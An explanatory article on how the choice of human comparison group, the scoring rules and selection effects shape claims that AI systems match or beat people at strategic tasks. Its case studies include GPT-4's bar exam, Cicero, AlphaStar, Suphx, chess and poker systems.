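# How the choice of human comparison group shapes claims about AI strategic capability

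## What a human comparison pool is and how it changes a result

A human comparison pool is the set of people whose results are compared with an AI system's result. Every claim that a system is "human-level", "in the top 10%" or "superhuman" relies on such a pool, even if the claim doesn't name it. The pool may consist of students playing a game for the first time, anonymous users of a website, hired contractors, or professionals at the top of their field. Researchers have compared machines with people since the early days of AI, partly because most readers understand human ability better than a raw benchmark score. The resulting headlines often contradict one another. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the contradiction to studies choosing different benchmark tasks and sampling different people.

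A human baseline is a score or time from a pool that evaluators use as their reference point. They can draw several baselines from one pool, such as its average score, its best score, or the time its typical member needed to finish.

Strategic capability means skill at choosing actions when the outcome depends on other agents or on an uncertain future. Chess, poker, bargaining and Diplomacy (a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move simultaneously) involve other agents, while forecasting involves an uncertain future. Programming fits the definition less well because it rarely involves an opponent, but people who estimate AI risk treat it as a comparable planning skill.

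### The usual pools

First-time players know the rules of a task and little more. A sample of the public is broader, ideally matching a country's population in age and education. For most games, it includes many people who have never played. Repeat players have played or forecast more than a stated minimum number of times. Professionals earn money or titles from the activity.

When an AI plays a reigning champion, the pool is a single person, so the match can produce a win or a loss but no percentile. "Superhuman" usually refers to this kind of comparison, while "human-level" can refer to almost any. An AI can also be compared with a team or crowd, which supplies a baseline that no individual produced, such as the median of two hundred people's forecasts.

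### One score, three percentiles

A percentile is the share of a named pool that scores below a given result. It therefore depends on both the AI and the pool, and it can change even if only the pool changes.

An invented game shows how much the choice of pool can change a result. Suppose an AI scores 1, and the scores of everyone who enters follow a normal distribution (the bell-shaped curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. The AI's percentile in any normally distributed pool can be found by subtracting the pool's mean from the AI's score, dividing by the pool's standard deviation, and looking up the share of a standard normal curve below the result.

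| Pool | Mean | Standard deviation | AI's distance from the mean, in the pool's standard deviations | AI's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entrants | 0 | 1 | +1 | 84th |
| Repeat players | +1 | 1 | 0 | 50th |
| Professionals | +2 | 0.5 | −2 | 2nd |

All three percentiles are correct. The professionals' narrow spread lowers the last one as much as their high average does. If their standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the same AI would be at the 16th percentile among them.

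The pool also affects how fast the AI seems to improve. If a new version scores 2 instead of 1, it rises from the 84th to the 98th percentile of all entrants, which looks like a modest gain by a system that was already good. The same change moves it from the 2nd to the 50th percentile of professionals, so to someone who followed only that comparison, the system would seem to go from very weak to average in one release.

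One possible remedy is to use the same pool for every test, and Romero and colleagues propose the world's population. They collected test questions with known human success rates, including many questions from school assessments and reasoning tests. They then asked language models to estimate what share of all living people would answer each question correctly, given the age, schooling and nationality of the people who took the test. They placed the questions on a logarithmic difficulty scale, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed and B is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. With B equal to 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3.

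To test the method, the researchers gave the models a subgroup's results, such as those of younger participants, and asked them to estimate the full sample's success rate, which the researchers already knew. The estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with them at about 0.83. By that measure, the adjustment made the results worse on the more culturally varied test. The original scales also assumed that the factor B was 10 for every ability, but the estimates ranged from about 1 for comprehension to about 32 for handling large volumes of material.

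A world pool would also make it hard to compare skill in strategic games. Most people have never played Diplomacy, so anyone who had learned the rules would probably rank near the top of humanity, and the percentile would barely measure skill among players.

### The best of ten, a hundred and a thousand

Many reports compare an AI with the winner of a contest and not with its average entrant. The size of the field then matters a good deal, because a larger sample reaches further into the tail of the distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean:

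expected best of n ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The formula gives 1.54 for 10 people drawn from the full pool of the invented game, 2.50 for 100 people, and 3.24 for 1,000. The first two results are close to the exact values listed in the web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which are 1.539 and 2.508.

An AI that scores 2 in that game outscores about 97.7% of entrants. The chance that it outscores every one of ten random entrants is 0.977^10, or about 79%, so it would usually finish first. Its chance of finishing first is about 10% against a hundred entrants and practically zero against a thousand. "Beat every human in the tournament" is thus a much stronger claim for a large tournament than for a small one, even when entrants come from the same population.

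Chess is a real example of the arithmetic. The 100 best male players in Germany perform better than the 100 best female players, but far more German men than women play. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess* (2009) calculated the gap expected from the difference in numbers alone and found that this difference accounted for 96% of the actual gap.

The same thing happens on the machine side when a developer enters many versions of an AI and reports the best. Chatbot Arena is a website that rates AIs by having visitors type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

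The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Since the copies had the same ability, the 17-point gap was chance. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, but the test with identical copies does not depend on anyone's motives.

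A developer with more entries can get a higher top rating by chance. The best of 27 draws is, on average, roughly 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If random error in the ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points above their true level. Comparing that copy with an average human, or with a person who had one attempt, would count the AI's luck as skill.

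### Why a crowd outscores its typical member

Forecasting studies often use a crowd's median forecast as the human baseline. The median is usually harder to beat than most of the individual forecasters, because they tend to make mistakes on different questions.

Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which then happen. Each person gives two of the events a probability of 80% and the third 20%, and the 20% falls on a different event for each person. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Each person scores 0.04 on the two good forecasts and 0.64 on the bad one, for an average of 0.24. The median forecast is 80% for every event, so the crowd scores 0.04, one-sixth of each member's average.

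For the mean of the forecasts, as opposed to the median, there is an exact rule:

squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

In the example, the mean forecast is 60% on every event. Its squared error is 0.16, which equals the members' average of 0.24 minus a variance of 0.08. Because variance is never negative, the mean forecast can never do worse on this measure than the members' average. The median can. If each of the three people had been wrong on two events out of three, the median would have been 20% on every event and scored 0.64, against the members' average of 0.44. Crowds do well when most people lean the right way on most questions and badly when they share a mistake.

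An AI can therefore beat the typical forecaster in a pool and still lose to the median of the pool's forecasts. A developer can get the same advantage for an AI by running one model many times, or several models once, and submitting the median of their answers.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes that many benchmarks reduce their human answers to a single label by majority vote, which discards the range of human judgment. Nobody can then work out from the label what share of the people an AI outperformed.

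### Elo ratings

In games, a rating often takes the place of a percentile. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the best-known system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. An Elo rating is a number estimated from wins and losses. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

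E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. For a player rated 1700 facing one rated 1500, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in a hundred games. Notes from the University at Buffalo give the same result for a 200-point lead. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains.

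After each game, each player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the size of the change. With K at 32, the favorite in the example gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every player on a site would not change any prediction. If two groups never play each other, their ratings can't be compared. For example, a beginners' club and a grandmasters' club could both start their members at 1500. After a year, each may have a member rated 1700, but the grandmaster would be much stronger. Lichess, a chess website, starts its players at 1500 and tells them that they cannot directly compare ratings from different sites.

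The problem is worse for an AI, because a system often plays on only one site or mostly against other programs. Singh and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model, a more general statistical model that includes Elo's system, gives reliable ratings only if every player is linked to every other through some chain of games and the games are a fair sample. The model also assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. A program with an unusual weakness could violate this assumption by beating strong players who had never seen the weakness and losing to a weaker player who had.

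### Selection effects and test conditions

A selection effect is a change in a result caused by who entered, who stayed in or whom the organizers counted, and not by skill at the task.

A comparison pool depends first on who chooses to take part. An open forecasting contest such as the Metaculus Cup is likely to attract people who already enjoy forecasting, which makes its pool stronger than the general public. An influx of beginners weakens a pool. If an AI outscores 50 of a site's 100 regulars, and then 100 newcomers join and it outscores 90 of them, it rises from the 50th percentile to the 70th even though it has not improved.

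Many organizers rank only players who have played a minimum number of games. Meta's researchers, for example, ranked Cicero, their Diplomacy-playing system, among people who had played more than one game. This kind of filter makes the pool harder by removing casual players, who tend to be weak. But it also removes people who did brilliantly in their only game and would otherwise fill the top of the table, so it can either raise or lower a system's rank.

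Dropout can change the human comparison pool during a contest, because people who are losing have more reason to quit than people who are winning. If organizers discard unfinished games, the humans who remain look stronger than those who started. If organizers count an abandoned game as a loss for the person who quit, the opponents who stayed get easy wins, and these include any AI, since an AI never quits.

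Other influences change how well the same people perform, and they shift a baseline just as effectively:

- Incentives. A participant on a flat fee has little reason to think hard about the fortieth question. A prize for first place brings more effort but can also reward gambling, because a bold forecaster has a better chance of coming first, and also of coming last, than a careful one of equal skill.
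- Time limits. A short limit generally favors the machine, which reads and writes faster. A long one lets people check their work and look things up.
- Practice. Someone who meets a game or a piece of software for the first time spends part of the session learning how it works, so a baseline from first attempts can understate what the same person would manage a week later. An AI may have seen thousands of similar tasks in training.
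- Knowing about the AI. People who know that they face a machine may hunt for its weaknesses or refuse to cooperate with it. Anonymous play removes both reactions, and with them the chance to learn how the system holds up against opponents who are trying to exploit it.

Readers can allow for these influences only when a study reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people were in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. These requirements would also suit studies of poker or forecasting.

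### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a percentile concerns a law exam, which tests legal knowledge and writing more than strategy. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American law graduates must pass to practice, with a score of 298, around the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the percentile.

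Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), tried to identify the comparison pool behind OpenAI's percentile figure. The body that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. But the figure matched an unofficial Illinois chart for the February 2019 exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. On the Illinois chart for July, the main sitting, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

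Even the July pool contains repeat takers, about 23% of the national total, so Martínez went on to estimate GPT-4's standing among people who were taking the exam for the first time. Their average score was about 287.6. Martínez assumed that their scores followed a normal distribution and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate, which put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. Restricting the pool to those who passed lowered the figure again. The most common pass mark is 270, and about 31% of first-time takers fall below it. Removing them leaves 69% of the group. Since 62% of all first-time takers scored below GPT-4, those who passed and still scored below it make up 62 − 31 = 31% of the group, and 31 divided by 69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which corresponds to a score of 300.)

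| Pool | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The lower rows depend on assumptions, mainly the normal curve and the use of one state's pass rate, and the upper rows are based on an Illinois exam that was similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam. Errors of a few points would not make the original claim correct. Whichever pool is used, candidates gain almost nothing from scoring above the pass mark, so a high percentile on this exam means less than it would on a test where every point counts toward admission.

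Martínez then checked GPT-4's multiple-choice score, and new trials gave nearly the same result as the original ones, 75.6% correct against 75.7%. But the score varied with the prompt. With a bare instruction to answer, GPT-4 got 70.9% right, which corresponds to the 64th percentile of first-time takers on that part of the exam. With worked examples and more detailed instructions, it got 79.5% right, which corresponds to the 87th percentile.

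The essay score was less reliable. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays did not report using an official marking guide or having training as bar examiners, and they compared its answers with sample "good" answers whose scores had not been published. Martínez estimated that a mark nine points lower would have put the essays below the 5th percentile of licensed attorneys. The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer, because its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark and a pass does not depend on who else sat the exam.

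## Play in anonymous online leagues and on rating ladders

Many games have websites where strangers play one another for a rating. A ladder is a ranking that updates as people play, and a league is a set of games with a shared table of results. Researchers can test an AI by giving it an account and letting it play whoever is online. This produces a concurrent baseline, meaning human results on the same task from the same period as the AI's. Researchers then don't have to reconstruct the human comparison pool afterwards, as Martínez did for GPT-4's bar exam.

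Anonymous online play gives an AI far more opponents than a laboratory could recruit, and they play because they want to win. The site's matching software usually picks the opponents, so developers have little chance to choose ones who suit their system. The opponents also already have ratings from games against each other.

The comparison group in an online league or ladder is limited to whoever is playing there at the time. Some accounts belong to casual players, and others are second accounts of strong players. Online formats also tend to be fast, which favors a machine. An opponent who plays the AI once, without knowing it is an AI, has little chance to find a weakness and exploit it in a later game.

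### Cicero's forty games

Meta's Cicero (2022), which played Diplomacy, is the best-known case. In this game, seven players each control a European power and try to capture supply centers, the 34 marked regions of the map. Players negotiate privately in pairs, and no agreement is binding. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, while planning software predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is now of historical interest.

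Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net between August and October 2022 (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The league had five-minute negotiation turns, and a game took up to two hours. Cicero faced 82 different people. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

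Cicero's opponents could not see usernames during a game. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told them which games included an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues said they withheld this because they wanted to learn whether Cicero could pass as human and expected disclosure to spoil the comparison. In an earlier experiment with a version of Diplomacy without messages, several players had tried to identify the AI to attack it. Diplomacy depends on alliances, so six people who agree to attack the AI can defeat it however skilled it is. After the study ended, the researchers told everyone about the AI and asked for consent to publish the conversations.

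During the 40 games, players sent no messages suggesting they had noticed that an AI was playing, though one person voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped the AI go undetected, since people in a hurry make odd mistakes too, and they propose slower formats as a harder test.

The skill of this pool is hard to determine. In a public question-and-answer session, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, described a mixture of new players and experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. A participant who reported finishing ahead of Cicero twice and behind it once replied that skill varied widely, but that the pool included none of the players whom Diplomacy players consider the best. This anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it doesn't contradict the team's description.

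### Why "more than double" is partly arithmetic

Meta AI said publicly that Cicero scored more than twice the average of its opponents. Because of the scoring rule, this ratio overstates Cicero's lead over an average player.

The league used sum-of-squares scoring. A player who captured more than half of the supply centers received 100% of the points. Otherwise the game stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of their center count. For example, if the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the squares add up to 238, so the leader receives 100/238, or 42%, of the points for holding 29% of the centers.

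Under either ending the seven scores add up to 100%. Once Cicero's average is known, its opponents' average follows from it:

(100 − 25.8) / 6 = 12.4

An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, so Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. Its ratio to its opponents' average was higher, at 2.1, because every point it gained also lowered their total. A player with share s scores 6s/(1 − s) times the average of the other six, so a player with a 25% share, which is 1.75 times an equal share, scores twice the others' average.

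The same rule also affects Cicero's rank, because every human in the results played against Cicero, which never played against itself. In a simple model, each player's expected share is proportional to a fixed strength, and an average opponent has a strength of 1. Cicero's 25.8% then implies a strength of about 2.1. A human of the same strength, playing against Cicero and five average players, would expect 2.1 / (2.1 + 2.1 + 5), or about 23%. Two of the league's repeat players averaged 24.5% over six games and 22.7% over eight, respectively, so in this model they were about as strong as Cicero, although they rank below it in the results.

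With only 40 games, chance also affects the average score. In the 280 simulated games in Cicero's supplement, its average score had a margin of error of 1.7 points. If scores against people varied as much from game to game, the margin for 40 games would be 1.7 × √(280/40), or about 4.5 points. Cicero's lead of 11.5 points over an equal share is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its exact place among the leaders is much less certain.

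### How the minimum-games filter changed Cicero's rank

The supplement lists every participant's average score and number of games, counting only games that included Cicero. Readers can therefore apply different filters to the same results.

| Minimum games played | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's place | Place as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12.0% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 8.7% |
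| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 8.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 10.5% |

The claim that Cicero ranked in the "top 10%" holds with a minimum of two or three games and narrowly fails with a minimum of one or five. Cicero's standing barely changes across these minimums, so its result would be impressive even without the filter.

Of the 82 humans, 37 played only one game with Cicero, and excluding them changed the comparison pool. Six of the 37 scored higher than Cicero's average, including four who scored above 45%, and thirteen scored zero. Both extremes are to be expected from single games. The one-time players averaged 10.7%, compared with about 12.7% per game for repeat players, so removing them made the pool slightly stronger but also removed most of the people ranked above Cicero. The top finisher among those with five or more games averaged 35% over eleven games.

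### A tournament that counted the best three games

The 40 games included an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which Cicero won. Participants could play up to six games, and the organizers ranked them by the average of their best three. Only six participants played five or more games.

A best-three rule rewards playing often. Suppose a player is equally likely to score 40% or 0% in each game. If they play three games, all three count, and their expected average is 20%. If they play six, only their best three count. The chance of at least three good games in six is 42/64, or about 66%. The expected average of the best three is about 34%, a gain of 14 points without any improvement at Diplomacy.

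The rule is reasonable for a hobby tournament because people with little time can take part and one bad evening doesn't ruin a player's score. But it makes the tournament a poor comparison between an AI and people, since an AI can always play the maximum number of games. First place in this tournament therefore adds little evidence beyond the 40-game average.

### Tactics and talk

Cicero's score does not show whether it won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

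Copies of Cicero first played 180 games against each other, filling all seven powers. In every game, three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. The three sent ordinary Cicero messages in 60 games, messages restricted to game actions in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the last 60. Messages about game actions produced the largest estimated gain for the sender, about 0.2 supply centers, with an uncertainty range from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia, a power of middling strength, gained 2.8 supply centers.

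This experiment is limited because it measured how copies of Cicero respond to messages, and people may respond differently. Extra messages made almost no difference against those copies. Bakhtin and colleagues had run similar simulations against six copies of a program that was trained to imitate human players and behaved somewhat like them. In those simulations, Cicero scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without them.

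The imitation program was no substitute for human opponents either. When Cicero was set to send more messages, as it did in the live league, it scored 50.4% against the imitators, about twice its score against people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people they recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four humans, and Cicero played the other powers. Humans filled 69 seats and Cicero 99. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league. The players knew they would face a computer but had to work out which powers it controlled.

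Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, including some against top players, and the researchers took this as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. Part of that total comes from Cicero holding 99 of the 168 seats, which would have produced about 14 wins if every seat had an equal chance. The difference per seat is still large, with Cicero winning 20% of the time and humans 6%. Luck alone would give Cicero 20 or more wins in only about one in a hundred such sets of games. The humans also played France, the easiest power to play, more often than any other power, so the assignment of powers probably didn't cause the gap.

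Cicero was less successful than human players at changing people's minds. Players entered their planned moves before each negotiation. The researchers counted a message as persuasive if it suggested a move that was not in the recipient's plan and the recipient then made that move. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. An automatic language parser identified the attempts and successes. About four in five of the cases it flagged were correct, so the exact rates are uncertain, though the difference is large.

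The players also treated Cicero differently. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2% of their messages to one another (45 of roughly 2,280). They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans. Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did according to the researchers' automatic measure, but only about half of the broken commitments that measure flagged were real.

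By the end of a game, players scored 0.81 at identifying Cicero, where 1 is perfect, and people in their first game against it scored 0.77. Cicero held about two-thirds of the other seats, so a player who always guessed "computer" would have been right fairly often. But the score was only 0.58 after the first turn, which suggests that players learned something during the game. Cicero probably passed as human in 2022 because its opponents had no reason to look for a machine, but its success at winning did not depend on that.

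### AlphaStar on the European StarCraft II ladder

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in test matches at the company's laboratory. At the time, AlphaStar could play only one of the game's three playable races, and only against opponents playing the same race. Scientific American reported that critics thought the matches unfair because of AlphaStar's superhuman speed and precision.

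DeepMind then limited AlphaStar's reflexes, extended it to all three races and moved to the public ladder on Battle.net, the game's official online service. In *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher, invited European players to opt in to matches against an anonymous AlphaStar. Vice reported that DeepMind chose blind matches so that people would not adopt special strategies against it. Players knew that AlphaStar was somewhere on the ladder, but not whether they were facing it. Most players opted in, according to the researchers' account in Vice, so refusals probably did not distort the pool of opponents much.

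Google DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of the ladder, with all three races. The Register (2019) put the number of players in the European region at about 90,000, so the remaining 0.2% would be about 180 people. Many professionals could therefore be stronger than AlphaStar, even though a percentile this high sounds close to its earlier victories over professionals.

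The rating also came from few games. The Register reported that the final version started from an intermediate version's rating and played 90 games of its own. Ninety games are enough to show that a system is far above the average player, but few opponents play it twice in that many games, and those who did could not know it because AlphaStar's identity was hidden. Its rank therefore shows how well it did against strong players using their normal strategies in 2019.

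### Suphx and the room that AI could not enter

Some sites restrict which people an AI can play against. Tenhou is a Japanese website for mahjong, a four-player game in which players draw and discard tiles to complete a winning hand. It had more than 350,000 active users when Microsoft tested its AI, Suphx, there. Tenhou ranks players in grades called dan. Its expert room admits AI systems and people of 4 dan or higher, while its phoenix room admits only humans of 7 dan or higher. Suphx therefore never played in the room where the best players spent most of their time.

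In *Suphx*, Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) reported that Suphx played 5,760 games in the expert room and reached 10 dan, which placed it above 99.99% of the site's ranked players. This percentile uses record rank, the highest rank a player has ever held. Record rank never falls, so it favors people who play many games, much as the best-three rule does. More than a hundred people had reached 10 dan, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these players' true levels could differ widely.

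For a better comparison, the Suphx researchers used stable rank, an estimate of long-term performance. For the human side, they counted only expert-room games that people played after reaching 10 dan. No individual had enough of these games for a reliable estimate, so the researchers pooled 8,031 games and treated the group as one player. The group had a stable rank of 7.46, compared with 8.74 for Suphx.

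| | First place | Second | Third | Fourth | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | 29.3% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 8.74 |
| Pooled 10-dan humans | 28.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 7.46 |

The finishing places are close, even though the gap in stable rank looks large. Tenhou's scoring penalizes last place heavily, and Suphx came last 1.8 percentage points less often. That difference is about 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is probably real.

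The result supports the claim that Suphx outperformed the average 10-dan player under expert-room conditions, but the pooled figure cannot show whether the best of these players were better than Suphx. The figure also comes from occasional visits to a room with less favorable scoring rules, where top players may have played less seriously.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two later systems, NAGA and Tencent's LuckyJ, have matched Suphx's rank of 10 dan on Tenhou, and that LuckyJ has beaten human professionals.

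### One chess model, two Lichess ratings

The same AI can have very different ratings even on one website. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network could play chess without searching through future moves. They used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to evaluate the legal moves in positions from ten million Lichess games, and trained a network to predict those evaluations. The network generally plays the move with the highest predicted value.

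In blitz games on Lichess, the largest version had a rating of 2895 against humans, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. The same network had a rating of 2299 against other programs. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2895 should score about 97 points in a hundred games against one rated 2299.

In the researchers' own tournament among programs, Stockfish was 412 points ahead of the network that had learned from it. With the settings that produced the training data, Stockfish had a rating of 2713 against programs. Someone who put all the ratings on one scale would wrongly conclude that the network had surpassed Stockfish.

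Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap, which they did not test:

- Humans often resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on. The network had trouble finishing won games because many moves looked equally good to it, and it could wander between plans until it drew or lost.
- Most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games link the two pools and their ratings may not be comparable.
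- The network made occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may punish these more reliably than people do.

If the gap exists only because the two pools use different scales, neither rating is wrong, and the gap is not evidence about the network. If programs punish mistakes that humans miss, the rating against humans overstates how well the network would do against a more exacting opponent. Resignations would also inflate that rating, because they end games before the part the network plays worst.

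The researchers had already reduced that last weakness. When the network and Stockfish both rated the network's top five moves as winning, Stockfish chose which one to play. The researchers also added randomness to the opening moves so that opponents could not win by repeating a successful game. Even so, they could not rule out that people would find weaknesses through repeated play.

None of this bears on whether computers can beat people at chess, which they have done for decades.

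### A 2026 ladder result with many repeat games

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), a more recent study, answers several of these objections. Generals.io is an online war game in which players expand across a grid, mostly out of each other's sight, and try to capture the opponent's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a system by having it play against itself, an approach related to those behind OpenAI Five and the strongest Stratego programs. The system played on the public one-against-one ladder for two months from April 2026.

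The system won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and came first in all ten weekly standings. An overall win rate depends on which opponents the site assigns, so Straka and colleagues also split the system's games by the opponent's rating. It won 88% of games against people rated below 80 and 70% against people rated 100 or more, the strongest group.

It also met some of the best players many times. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player in the game's history. It won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating. The system used the same two account names throughout, so regulars had a chance to recognize it and adjust. It won 12 of the 15 games it played against these two players after the two months ended. Fifteen games are too few to rule out gradual adaptation, but there is no sign that either player had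 found a reliable way to beat it.

Weekly standings can depend on how a site calculates ratings. The researchers therefore collected all 173,776 ranked games from the period, combined accounts that belonged to the same person, and recalculated everyone's rating from the same starting value. They tried three values of K, which sets how far one game moves an Elo rating. A larger K gives recent games more weight. They then resampled whole days of play many times to estimate the chance that another player would have a rating at least as high.

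| K | Recent games that the rating mainly reflects | System's lead | Chance that anyone matches it | Chance that someone with 100 or more games matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 40 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | about 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | about 10 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

Requiring at least 100 games hardly changes the AI's lead, but it clearly makes the AI's first place look more secure because it removes lucky streaks. With K at 40, a person can approach the top after a few good days, and at least one of more than 14,000 people is likely to have had them. The minimum reduces the pool to 571 people and roughly halves the risk of the AI losing first place for the two larger values of K. With K at 20, the strongest rival in 43% of the resamples was someone who had a good run and had played between 50 and 100 games.

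Another rating method initially gave at least a 97.7% chance that the system was stronger than all 571 regulars. When the researchers let uncertainty grow for people who had stopped playing, the figure fell to between 65% and 72%. The system remained first under every method. Its long record against the two best humans is more persuasive than any of these probabilities because it doesn't depend on a rating formula or on guesses about inactive players.

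The format still favors a machine, because each turn lasts half a second and the system needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move. The evidence supports calling the system "superhuman" in Generals.io at normal speed, the only speed the ladder uses.

### Language models

Tests of general-purpose language models have used parts of this design. Ruoss and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model now several generations old, in their chess study. It had a Lichess rating of 1755 against programs. They did not test it against people, so this rating cannot be compared with an ordinary Lichess user's.

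*CodeClash* (2025) replaced live opponents with programs that people had written earlier. In one part of the benchmark, a language model writes a program for Core War, a contest between programs inside a simulated computer, and works its way up a ranking of 264 human-written entries. The model revises its program between rounds. To advance, it must win at least three of seven rounds against the current opponent, including the seventh. Its score is the rank of the strongest opponent it defeats, and the researchers report the best of five attempts.

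Fixed opponents make the test easy to run and repeat, but the model can revise its code against the human authors' programs after each round, while the authors cannot respond. A model can also advance after losing four rounds out of seven, and reporting the best of five attempts adds some luck. Reaching a given rank is therefore easier than earning the same rank in a live contest among the authors.

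Anonymity may also be easier to maintain in games without conversation. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), twelve chess players rated at least 1700 played LLAMIA, which combines a language model with a chess network. They identified it as a machine in only 39% of trials, less often than they would have by guessing. They identified another version, which received the chess information as written summaries, in 72% of trials. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that details of a system's design can determine whether players in a blind test recognize it as a machine.

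## Matches against invited professionals and what repeated play found later

Researchers who want stronger opponents than a public ladder supplies can invite players by name and pay them. The result is usually reported as an AI that "beat professionals". The strength of that claim depends on whom the organizers accepted as a professional and how long those players had to study the system. Poker is a good comparison because three projects between 2016 and 2019 each defined "professional" differently.

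### Three definitions of a poker professional

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus all played no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, everyone shares up to five public ones, and a player can bet anything up to their whole stack of chips. DeepStack and Libratus played the two-player version, known as heads-up, and Pluribus played the six-player version. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin, and a heads-up player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb per hand.

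In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used the loosest definition of a professional, accepting players who described themselves as professionals when they registered. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit players through its national member organizations, and 33 players from 17 countries took part online in late 2016. The researchers asked each player to complete 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three best players who finished. They mention no other pay.

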